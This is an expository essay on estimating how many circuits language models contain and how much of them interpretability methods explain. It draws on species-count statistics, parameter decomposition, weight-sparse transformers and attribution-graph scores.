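Minniti and colleagues also wrote by hand a program for naming numbers, which came to 20 quanta. The count therefore depends on where one stops, but the three figures for this task are within a factor of two. That is encouraging, although number naming follows a short, known procedure. They have not tested the method on natural language or large language models, and they don't know whether it would find the same units in a second training run.

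### Estimating what a sample has missed

The methods from ecology need no theory of how models learn. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a second trip would find. Corbet had caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice and 44 three times, according to *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015). For a second trip of the same length, a formula that I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin published in 1956 adds and subtracts these counts in turn:

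118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + 29 − … = 75 new species

Species that the collector barely caught are informative because there are probably others like them that he barely missed.

*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) separates three questions that people often confuse: how likely the next observation is to be something new, how many new kinds a further sample will contain, and how many kinds exist in total.

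The Good–Turing estimate answers the question about the next observation. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in N observations, then

chance that the next observation is new ≈ f₁ / N

Statisticians call this chance the missing mass. The formula comes from setting aside one observation at a time and checking whether its kind appears among the rest. For f₁ of the N observations it doesn't, because their kind was seen only once.

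The total number of kinds is harder to estimate. A common formula is Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, which also uses f₂, the number of kinds seen exactly twice:

total ≈ kinds observed + f₁² / (2f₂)

This estimate is best read as a minimum. Its second term roughly equals the number of kinds missed if all kinds are equally common, at least in a large sample, but the true number is higher if some kinds are much rarer than others.

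Suppose a researcher picks 100 tokens at random from ordinary text and identifies the one mechanism behind each prediction. She finds 30 mechanisms, of which 12 appear once, 6 appear twice and the rest appear more often. The Good–Turing estimate is 12/100, so the next token has a 12% chance of involving a new mechanism. The Chao1 estimate is 30 + 144/12, or 42 mechanisms in total.

A different assumption about the rare mechanisms gives a very different result. If frequencies follow a power law, Eriksson recommends predicting the number of new kinds in a further sample r times as large as

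kinds observed × ((1 + r)^a − 1)

where a is the share of observed kinds that appear only once. In the invented sample, a is 12/30, or 0.4. After a hundred times as many further observations, the researcher should have seen about 190 mechanisms, and the number would keep rising after that. Her sample is too small to tell which assumption is right.

### How many theorems language models know

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied this kind of statistics to the knowledge of language models. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each theorem appeared. They then used a smoothed version of the Good–Toulmin formula to estimate how many more theorems would appear in a hundred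 times as many answers. The smoothing gives less weight to the formula's later terms, which otherwise fluctuate wildly when the further sample is larger than the original.

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 1,035 | 1,331 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
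| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 |

ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but its estimated total after the correction is lower. The estimates also depend on what counts as a theorem. When Li and colleagues also accepted lemmas, laws, formulas and the like, the estimate for ChatGPT-4o doubled to 2,410.

The estimated number of theorems was more than six times as high for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is more likely because Claude kept naming the same famous theorems than because Llama knows that many more. The method estimates how many theorems a model would eventually name in response to a particular prompt, so it misses any theorem that the model can prove but never lists. Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions and more random sampling raised the estimates.

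The hundredfold extrapolation is also doubtful. To check their estimates, the researchers hid part of the data and predicted how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were accurate, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the visible part. Eriksson notes that without further assumptions, predictions are reliable only up to a multiple that grows with the logarithm of the sample size. For 600,000 answers the natural logarithm is about 13, so a factor of 100 is probably too large.

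Li and colleagues chose a factor of 100 because their estimates levelled off at around 80. But the smoothed formula always levels off, because the weight on each count approaches a fixed number as the factor grows. In the version that worked best for most of the models, the weights approach 8 for theorems seen once, −28 for those seen twice and 56 for those seen three times. So the estimate would level off even if the models had encoded an unlimited number of rare theorems.

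No published work appears to apply these estimators to sparse autoencoder features or to circuits. The nearest example is *UCS* (Xin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which aims to choose better examples for a prompt. It clusters candidate examples by a model's internal activity and uses smoothed Good–Turing to estimate how many clusters a selection has left out. This often improved accuracy, by up to 6.2 percentage points for one selection method on standard classification tasks. But the clusters are groups of similar inputs, and two inputs can produce similar internal activity without using the same circuit.

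### Why the mapped circuits don't work as a sample

The same formulas don't give useful estimates when applied to the circuits that researchers have already mapped. If we treat each of the roughly fifteen circuits mapped by hand as one observation, the Good–Turing estimate is 15/15, a 100% chance that the next circuit will be new. Chao1 would require dividing by zero, since no circuit appears exactly twice. Researchers have found some of these circuits repeatedly, including the induction circuit and the Dallas circuit, but only because they went looking for them, so how often a circuit appears in the literature is not evidence of how often a model uses it.

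Circuit researchers mostly choose simple tasks that the model does well, whereas Corbet didn't choose which species of butterfly to catch, though his sample wasn't perfectly random either. A circuit also reaches the list only if researchers can make sense of it with their tools. Attribution graphs fail on most prompts, and the mechanisms the model uses on those prompts may be quite different from the ones in the successful graphs. The automatic circuits have a similar bias, because Marks and colleagues kept only confident, correct predictions and removed those that involve induction. Collecting more circuits in the same way would not correct these biases.

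A better sample would start from randomly drawn tokens, with every circuit behind each prediction identified. But someone would still have to decide which circuits are the same, and the estimates depend heavily on that decision. Suppose a second researcher, looking at the same invented sample, decides that four of the six mechanisms seen twice are each two mechanisms seen once. The sample now has 34 mechanisms, 20 seen once and 2 seen twice. The missing mass rises from 12% to 20%, and the Chao1 estimate rises from 42 to 134.

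Most of this trouble doesn't arise with theorems, because they have names. Li and colleagues point out that their method would be much harder to apply to proof techniques, since it is difficult to identify which techniques a proof uses and one proof may use several. It is likewise difficult to identify which circuits a model uses to produce an output, and one output may involve several.

Statisticians have a partial solution for observations that contain several kinds at once. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019) show in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* that the ratio f₁/N still works, but now estimates how many new kinds the next observation will contain, so it can be greater than 1. They assume that the kinds occur independently, but circuits that serve the same topic or language will tend to be active together.

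Eriksson drops the independence assumption but requires a limit on how many kinds one observation can contain. To explain why, he imagines that all the animals live in one cave, so an expedition finds either all of them or none. If it finds none, there is no formula for working out how many there are. A model could likewise have a group of circuits that are active only on some very unusual kind of input.

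Even an ideal sample would leave the total uncertain, because most kinds of circuit could be very rare. Suppose a model has a million obscure circuits that together account for 1% of its predictions, with one circuit per prediction. Each is then active on one token in 100 million. A researcher who studied 10,000 random tokens would find about 100 of these circuits, nearly all of them only once. She could correctly conclude that the circuits she missed account for about 1% of predictions, but she could not tell whether there were ten thousand of them or a million.

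The quantization model suggests an even longer tail. With the exponent measured for the Pythia models, the million most common quanta would cover only about 70% of uses, and rarer ones would account for the other 30%.

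## Counting every part of a small model

The most direct way to count a model's parts is to take the model apart completely. In 2026, researchers did this with a language model of 67 million parameters and found about 10,000 parts in use. At the same rate, a model with a trillion parameters would have roughly 150 million. The count for the small model is fairly reliable, but extending it to a large model depends on assumptions that the team's own results make doubtful.

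### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition breaks down a model's weights, which stay the same for every input, whereas sparse autoencoders break down its activity, which changes with each one. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) developed a version of parameter decomposition that works on a whole language model. Several of them work at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

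The first step is to write each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a rank-1 matrix called a parameter subcomponent, or piece for short. It takes the incoming vector's component along the direction v and outputs that amount along the direction u. Δ is the part of the original matrix that the pieces don't account for, and training keeps it small. A 768 by 768 matrix has about 590,000 entries, while each piece has 1,536 numbers in its two vectors. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for the possibility that the model computes in superposition.

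A matrix can be split like this in endless ways. The rest of the procedure looks for a split in which each input needs only a few pieces. A second network reads the model's activity and gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. The training program then multiplies each piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. A piece with an importance of 0 can take any strength, and the model's predictions should stay the same whatever that strength is. Training checks this with random values of r, and also with values that an adversary (a separate optimisation process) chooses to do as much damage as possible.

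Training also penalises the second network for marking pieces as important, so it learns to mark as few as it can. An extra penalty applies to pieces that many tokens need. One piece that half of all tokens need is penalised more than two pieces together that are each needed by a quarter of tokens, which makes the method less likely to merge two unrelated jobs into one piece.

The adversary is there to rule out uninformative solutions such as a lookup table, with a separate piece for every training text, each reproducing the model's output on that text alone. With all the other pieces off, the lookup table would score perfectly but reveal nothing about the model. It fails when the adversary can turn the supposedly unneeded pieces back on in any combination, because they then interfere with each other.

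### About 10,000 pieces in use

Bushnaq and colleagues took apart a four-layer model trained on part of The Pile, a public collection of text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into pieces, leaving out the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. They allowed 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were alive. An average token position used 205 of the alive pieces, or 2.1%. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, an average token used less than 0.003% of the alive features, so these pieces seem to be much more general-purpose than features.

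The first layer has 3,709 pieces and the second has 848. One of the second layer's matrices, which helps determine where attention goes, has 15 alive pieces, although rebuilding a matrix of that size exactly generally takes 768. Most attention pieces span several heads. For example, the model attends to the previous token mainly through one pair of pieces that acts in several heads at once, and both are needed for nearly every token.

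Dictionaries of features keep growing when researchers allow more features. To test whether this decomposition also grows, the team repeated it with half, twice and four times as many pieces allowed. The number of pieces alive stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in every run, while the transcoders they trained for comparison used nearly all the features allowed. This is probably the best evidence so far that a language model can have a definite number of parts.

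The exact number is less definite. One of the four runs compared here is the main decomposition, which has 9,972 alive pieces by the team's other count. The two counts use different tests for whether a piece is alive, and the choice of test changes the result by almost half. The penalties also affect the count. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, too weak a penalty on frequently used pieces tends to produce fewer pieces, each doing several jobs.

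### Whether they are the model's own pieces

A count means little if the pieces don't work the way the model does. The team measured how well the model still predicts text when it runs on the pieces:

| What runs | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces fully on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces on, the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
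| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss. With only the 205 or so pieces that the method marks as necessary for each token, the model predicts as well as it did about an eighth of the way through training. Models learn most of what lowers the loss early on, but the short list of pieces still leaves out much of what this model learned later.

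The adversary does more damage. The divergence between the original predictions and the altered ones was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320. The adversary could only change pieces that were supposedly unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues think some fragility is unavoidable, because an adversary can keep all the noise from inactive circuits that pushes in one direction and remove the rest. They don't know how much robustness is enough, but they expect a better decomposition could withstand substantially more than this one.

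Another check is to rerun the method from different random starting values. Between two runs, the directions that the pieces write along had an average best-match similarity of 0.48, where 1 means identical and untrained pieces score 0.13. For whole pieces, which have to match in both directions, the figure was 0.28. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored higher, at 0.61 to 0.81. So the number of pieces is more reproducible than the pieces are. The team suggests that there may be many equally faithful ways to divide up a network, in which case the count might still be meaningful even though no single list of pieces is correct.

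The method could also undercount circuits that are always in use. According to the discussion under *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the forum post that announced the work, the method would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if every token used all of them.

There is also some practical evidence that the pieces are real. The team changed what a single piece writes and got the model to turn emoticons into surprised faces. They could make this edit without any training because they knew what the piece did. However, they had picked an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better.

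### Six pieces or 150

Listing a model's pieces doesn't show which of them work together as circuits. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the small model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that preserves this prediction while an adversary interferes with all the others, and their search returned 150. The strongest links among these pieces form two routes. One uses attention in the last layer to carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost". The other responds to the verb and makes pronouns more likely.

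Without the adversary, the search returned only six pieces, almost all from the same two routes. They gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. But once the adversary could adjust the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces can produce the answer, but they don't suppress the parts of the model that make other words more likely. Even with the 150 pieces protected from the adversary, the probability was only 0.443, so that circuit is incomplete too.

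The result was similar for a prompt that requires the model to close an angle bracket, with 158 pieces under the strict test and 14 under the lenient one. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a large share of earlier circuit research has the same problem, because it tested circuits without an adversary. If they are right, many published circuits are much too small.

The strict circuits overlap heavily. The circuit for "her" had 150 pieces. When "prince" replaced "princess", the circuit for "his" had 160, including 95 of the same pieces. Splitting the weights doesn't answer whether these are two circuits or one circuit for pronouns, a question that also came up with hand-picked tasks.

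A smaller example shows that one circuit can consist of many pieces. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied an earlier version of the method to a toy model with a single induction circuit, and the method split the model into 16 pieces. Eleven of them were in one matrix, which needs several because it has to carry the identity of the token being copied, and one direction is not enough to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

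A language model wrote short labels for 10,000 pieces of the 67-million-parameter model, so nearly all of its pieces now have a description. However, the team traced only a handful of behaviours through them and did not try to understand all 150 pieces involved in producing "her".

### Models that are easier to take apart

Another option is to train a model that needs no decomposition. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

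The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, a program removed as many parts as it could while keeping the model accurate. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only those circuits from the full model severely damaged its performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

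The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The neurons and attention channels involved have 41 connections in total, so most of their connections serve some other purpose.

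A second circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. This suggested that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model undercount the depth. Long lists did cause this error, both in the sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability. The result suggests that sparse models can help explain ordinary ones, though it covers only one circuit.

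Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about one researcher-day each. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. As a possible workaround, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the two at every layer. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model changed the ordinary model's choice of mark.

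Since most of the weights are zero, one could try to explain every weight that remains. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried this on a sample of the remaining weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They removed one weight at a time, noted which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program that predicts when the weight matters. An explanation passed if it accounted for at least three quarters of the weight's effect and still worked on new text.

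About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed the strictest version of this test, as did 10% in another sparse model. In two ordinary models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparse training therefore helps a lot, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short explanation, and the test shows only when a weight matters, not what it does. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public viewer with automatic labels for all the MLP neurons of one such model, but warned that nobody had fully validated it.

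### Ordinary neurons as the parts

Researchers may also be able to use the neurons a model already has. Arora and colleagues, who found neurons to be as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the output of each MLP, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. When they used the values between the two matrices instead, circuits in Llama 3.1 8B became about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better estimate of each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form.

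For the Dallas question, their program selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups much like those Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer for every group except the one for "state". In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

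Neurons are practical to count because there is no dictionary to train, there is no error term, and the list is the same every time. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all. But the designers chose that number before training began, so it isn't evidence of how many things the model learned to do. In the Dallas example, 234 of the 257 neurons also have no clear role. There are also far more links than neurons, and reproducing 80% of the behaviour in the verb task took around 100,000 links.

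### From 10,000 pieces to a trillion parameters

The 67-million-parameter model has one alive piece for every 6,700 parameters, which gives the figure of 150 million for a model with a trillion. But the team split up only 28 million of the parameters. The rest are in the token tables, which take up more than half of this model but would be a very small part of a large one. Counting only the parameters that were actually split gives 2,800 per piece and more than doubles the estimate:

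| Basis of the estimate | Pieces in a trillion-parameter model |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 pieces in 67 million parameters | 150 million |
| 10,000 pieces in 28 million parameters | 360 million |
| 6,750 pieces in 28 million parameters | 240 million |
| Growth with width and depth only | about 9 million |

The last row drops the assumption that pieces grow in proportion to parameters. When a matrix becomes twice as wide and twice as tall, it has four times as many entries, but rebuilding it takes only twice as many rank-1 pieces. The small model would need 18,432 pieces to rebuild all its matrices exactly, and the number it uses is 54% of that. If that share stayed the same, a trillion-parameter model with 100 layers and the same proportions would have about 9 million pieces. Nobody knows which kind of growth is closer to the truth. All four figures are far below the theoretical ceilings, so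 the ceilings don't help to choose between them.

The extrapolation also assumes that a larger model trains on as much text per parameter. The small model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, or nearly 800 per parameter. At that ratio, a trillion-parameter model would need close to 800 trillion tokens. A large model trained on less text per parameter might learn fewer pieces per parameter, or it might use its extra capacity to keep separate the pieces that a small model has to merge.

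The text and the tasks would have to be similar too. Bushnaq and colleagues were struck by how many of the 10,000 pieces help close brackets and quotations, and they suggest that this is one of the few tasks simple enough for such a small model. A frontier model surely doesn't need thousands of times as many pieces to close brackets. It presumably uses most of its capacity for things the small model can't do at all, and the small model provides no evidence of how many pieces those take.

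Then there is the step from pieces to circuits. If each circuit has the same number of pieces and each piece belongs to the same number of circuits, then

circuits = pieces × circuits per piece / pieces per circuit

If each circuit has 150 pieces and each piece belongs to ten circuits, the small model has about 670 circuits, and a model with 360 million pieces has 24 million. If each piece belongs to a thousand circuits, the totals are 67,000 and 2.4 billion. Nobody has measured how many circuits a piece belongs to, but the number is probably high, since an average piece is in use on one token in 50. Amodei's "millions" fits within this range, but so do numbers a hundred times larger.

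It is also uncertain whether the method works on larger models. The team's May 2026 announcement, quoted by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". In September, *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reported that it had succeeded only on a four-layer model, and that its pieces in larger models could not be interpreted and were poor for editing. That paper proposes a competing method, which is an incentive to stress the failures, but no count from a large model has been published to compare with its findings.

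Decomposing the small model showed that researchers can count every piece of a network trained on ordinary text, and that the count need not grow when the method allows more pieces. A frontier model can do everything the small one can and much more, so it very likely has more than 10,000 pieces, but the small model's count is little help in estimating how many more. To find out, researchers would have to decompose several models of different sizes, trained on the same text, and see how the count grows. Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed a two-layer model, but they trained it on simple stories, so comparing the two models could not separate the effect of size from the effect of the text.

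## Measuring how much has been explained

Nearly every piece of Bushnaq and colleagues' small model has a label, but few of its behaviours have been traced, so how much of the model they have explained depends on the measure. For larger models, which nobody has taken apart completely, researchers measure how closely a dictionary of features reproduces the model's activity, how well the model predicts text when it runs on those features, or how much of an answer they can trace back to the prompt. None of the resulting percentages is the share of the model's circuits that has been explained.

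### Reconstruction error

Reconstruction error compares the activity that a dictionary rebuilds with the real activity. If y is a layer's MLP output for one token and ŷ is the rebuilt version, then

unexplained share = average of |y − ŷ|² / average of |y − ȳ|²

where ȳ is the layer's average output. A dictionary that returned the average every time would leave 100% unexplained, and a perfect one would leave 0%. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised error of about 11.5% for their largest dictionary for the 18-layer test model, which has 10 million features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, the error is 21.7%.

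In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters. The best one, with only about 1.2 million features, left an average of 27% unexplained, but the share varied widely between layers. In a version that allowed every layer the same number of active features, the unexplained share was 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. According to Lindsey and colleagues, features for abstract concepts are typically in the middle of a model, so the transcoders may be worst at explaining the part researchers most want to understand.

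Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but slowly. In tests by Zhuo and colleagues, each doubling lowered the error by about 11% of its value, for example from 27% to 24%. If that trend continued, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features, or roughly 90 million. This is a long extrapolation, because the tests covered only a fourfold range of dictionary sizes.

Reconstruction error also gives equal weight to everything in a layer's activity, whether or not the rest of the model uses it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested this in Gemma 3 4B by keeping only the most active neurons in each layer and training a simple linear correction for the output. This method rebuilt the activity much less accurately than a transcoder did, yet it kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Adding more corrections improved the reconstruction but not the predictions.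 Some of what a transcoder reproduces therefore seems to have little effect on behaviour, and a dictionary can lower its reconstruction error by reproducing more of it.

### Loss and next-token agreement

Researchers can also run the model on the rebuilt activity and see how much its loss rises. One way to turn this into a percentage is to compare it with the damage from removing the same parts altogether:

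share kept = (loss with parts removed − loss with replacement) / (loss with parts removed − original loss)

Removing large parts of a model can ruin it, so almost any replacement looks good in comparison. The small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has a loss of 2.71, which rises to 2.94 when it runs only on the pieces marked as important. Suppose removing the decomposed matrices would raise the loss to 7. The pieces would then keep (7 − 2.94) / (7 − 2.71), or 95%, of what those matrices contribute. Measured by equivalent training compute, the same pieces keep only 12%, because the last small reductions in loss take most of the compute.

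Next-token agreement, a simpler measure, is the share of prompts on which the replacement model and the original have the same most likely next token. The largest replacement model for the 18-layer model agreed with the original on about 50% of prompts, which is far better than chance because there are tens of thousands of possible tokens.

Ameisen and colleagues measured this on random pieces of text, but only where the original model predicted the next token correctly and with less than 80% confidence, to leave out tokens that are too easy to be interesting. Ordinary text also includes many easy tokens, which could raise agreement, and tokens that the original model gets wrong, which may lower it.

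The test can both understate and overstate how much the features explain. The replacement model's errors in one layer change the input to the next, so a single bad reconstruction can make the answer wrong. But the replacement model keeps the original's attention heads, so when the two models agree, some of that agreement comes from components that the features do not describe.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report a much higher figure, 98.7%, for the smallest Qwen3 model. They used a narrow set of prompts in which the model manages an AI agent's memory by extracting facts from a conversation, deciding whether to add, change or delete stored facts, or answering a question from them. Despite the high agreement, switching off the ten top features in the circuit for extracting facts, or in the one for answering questions, had no detectable effect beyond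 that of switching off random features. Only the circuit for deciding what to do with a stored fact passed this test. A replacement model can evidently give the right answers without making it easy to find out how the original does so.

### Completeness and replacement scores

Attribution graphs allow a finer measure because they show where the unexplained part enters. Researchers can use them to calculate how much of the influence on the answer comes from features and how much from error nodes. Anthropic uses two scores for this, which Zhuo and colleagues define exactly in an appendix.

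Both scores are calculated from the strength of each link, regardless of whether it promotes or suppresses, with the links into each node scaled to add up to 1. A node's influence on the output is calculated by multiplying the links along each path from the node to the output, then adding the results for all the paths. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes only through features. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, taken over the output and all the features and weighted by their influence on the output. The output has a weight of 1.

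Take a tiny graph with one feature. The output gets 0.8 of its input from the feature and 0.2 from an error node. The feature gets 0.75 of its input from the prompt and 0.25 from another error node. The two scores are

replacement = 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60

completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.8) = 1.4 / 1.8 ≈ 0.78

The replacement score is lower because it requires the whole route back to the prompt to be free of errors. The completeness score gives credit for each explained step, even if an earlier step is partly unexplained. The 1.8 in the denominator is also the average number of steps in a path. Tracing backwards from the output always takes one step, and 80% of the influence goes through the feature and takes a second. Since all the error influence has to enter at some node, the two scores have a simple relationship:

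1 − completeness = (1 − replacement) / average number of steps

In the tiny graph, that is 0.40 / 1.8 ≈ 0.22. A graph with long paths can therefore have a high completeness score even when little of the answer can be traced all the way back to the prompt. If a chain has five steps and each is 80% explained, its completeness score is 0.80 but its replacement score is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

The same difference appears in real graphs. Ameisen and colleagues give scores for one representative prompt, a sentence about the US patent office that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The graph from their cross-layer transcoder has a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With separate transcoders for each layer, completeness is almost as high, at 0.78, but the replacement score drops to 0.37. Separate transcoders also tend to produce longer paths. On another prompt, their average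 path had 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for a cross-layer transcoder.

For a larger open model, Zhuo and colleagues averaged the scores over 100 prompts. They compared four cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B that differ mainly in how they decide which features may be active:

| Rule for active features | Active per token | Activity unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
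| A threshold for each feature | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| The same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| A total for a whole batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| A total for each token, shared between layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The transcoder with the worst reconstruction has the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more explained routes to the output. Making the graph more complicated can therefore raise the score. The best replacement score is close to the 0.61 in Anthropic's 2025 example, and the best completeness score is higher, at 0.90 compared with Anthropic's 0.80, but the models, prompts and dictionary sizes all differ. Few comparable figures exist for bigger open models, partly because cross-layer transcoders are rare for them. For Gemma 3,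 McDougall and colleagues released them only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

Which tool is better can also depend on the measure. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, neurons with a small correction preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did. But graphs made from a limited number of neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs made from Google's transcoders.

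### The right answer by a different route

For any single prompt, Anthropic's method can build a replacement model that reproduces the original model's output exactly, because the method adds the errors back in as fixed amounts. This guarantees the match, so the match is not evidence that the features work as the original model does. To test that, researchers have to make the same change in both models and compare the effects.

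Ameisen and colleagues ran this test on the 18-layer model. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The differences grew with each further layer. The largest dictionaries, which have the lowest reconstruction error, did slightly worse than smaller ones. The researchers also switched off individual features on 20 prompts and recorded how other features changed. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs had predicted. The graphs are accurate enough to suggest experiments, but many individual links could still be wrong.

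A more direct method compares how an MLP and its transcoder respond to any small change in their input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found a similarity of only about 0.3 between the two in Gemma 3 4B. The features that closely copy a single neuron reached 0.3 by themselves, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. Those other features help reconstruct the MLP's activity, but they respond to input changes quite differently from the MLP.

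Many of the features are also unstable. When a dictionary with a million features was trained twice, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other run. The unmatched features still lower reconstruction error as much as matched ones that reproduce the same activity. Some of them may still be useful to people, since the transcoders had features for the colour red, which no single neuron represented cleanly. It is unclear whether the model itself uses those features.

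The results of steering experiments may depend on the dictionary even more than graph scores do. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tests Anthropic's finding about planned rhymes in open models by changing features and measuring how the probability of a chosen word changes. With some transcoders, the change made the word 100,000 to 10 million times as likely, raising its probability to between 0.48 and 0.85. With others, the word became only 3.8 to 157 times as likely, and its probability never rose above five in a million. The paper attributes the difference to the transcoders rather than the models. It also recommends reporting the probabilities themselves, because a word that starts with a tiny probability can remain unlikely even after a huge increase. In one test, a 33,860-fold increase left the word with a probability of only 0.009.

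### What pruning and labelling lose

Scores for a full graph describe something that nobody reads. Before people look at a graph, a program prunes it, and the nodes it removes then count as errors. For a prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues list the following scores:

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
| --- | --- |
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

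The default graph therefore has a completeness of 0.70, and a person studying it will usually simplify it further by grouping features and leaving some out. In one project, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a program groups features by checking how each one responds to a set of related prompts. On two prompts about capitals, the labelled parts of the graphs had an average replacement score of 0.53 and a completeness of 0.83. These are respectable scores, but the prompts are among the best-studied in the field.

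The diagrams in Anthropic's papers have no such score. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to calculate one because the diagrams often leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that indicate that the prompt is a maths problem. The diagram of the route from Dallas to Texas to Austin shows what the researchers found most interesting, and they did not calculate what share of the answer it accounts for.

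Labels can also be wrong, and none of these scores measure that. Randomly swapping all the labels in a graph would leave its completeness unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues initially mislabeled a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" as a feature for any sum ending in 5, because of the text that followed it in their examples. They could correct the label by checking the feature on all 10,000 two-digit problems. There is no equivalent list of every possible harmful request, so a wrong label for a feature involved in refusals would be much harder to notice.

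Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Haiku. This figure comes closest to measuring human understanding, but it is also the least exact. It depends on which prompts they tried and what they found satisfying, and they say it is difficult to quantify precisely. Harder or stranger prompts would presumably have lowered it.

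Failures on this measure are also hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhyme words in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, they could not tell whether the model had not planned the rhyme or the dictionary lacked the right features.

### Why no score gives the share of circuits

These percentages have different denominators: the variation in a layer's activity, a difference in loss, the influence in a graph, or a number of prompts. None is a percentage of the total number of circuits, which is still unknown.

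Suppose a model has 1,000 circuits, and ten of them produce 90% of the variation in its activity. A dictionary that captured only those ten would have a reconstruction error of 10%, although it covered just 1% of the circuits. A dictionary with features for all 1,000 circuits could still have a high reconstruction error if it reproduced each of them only roughly.

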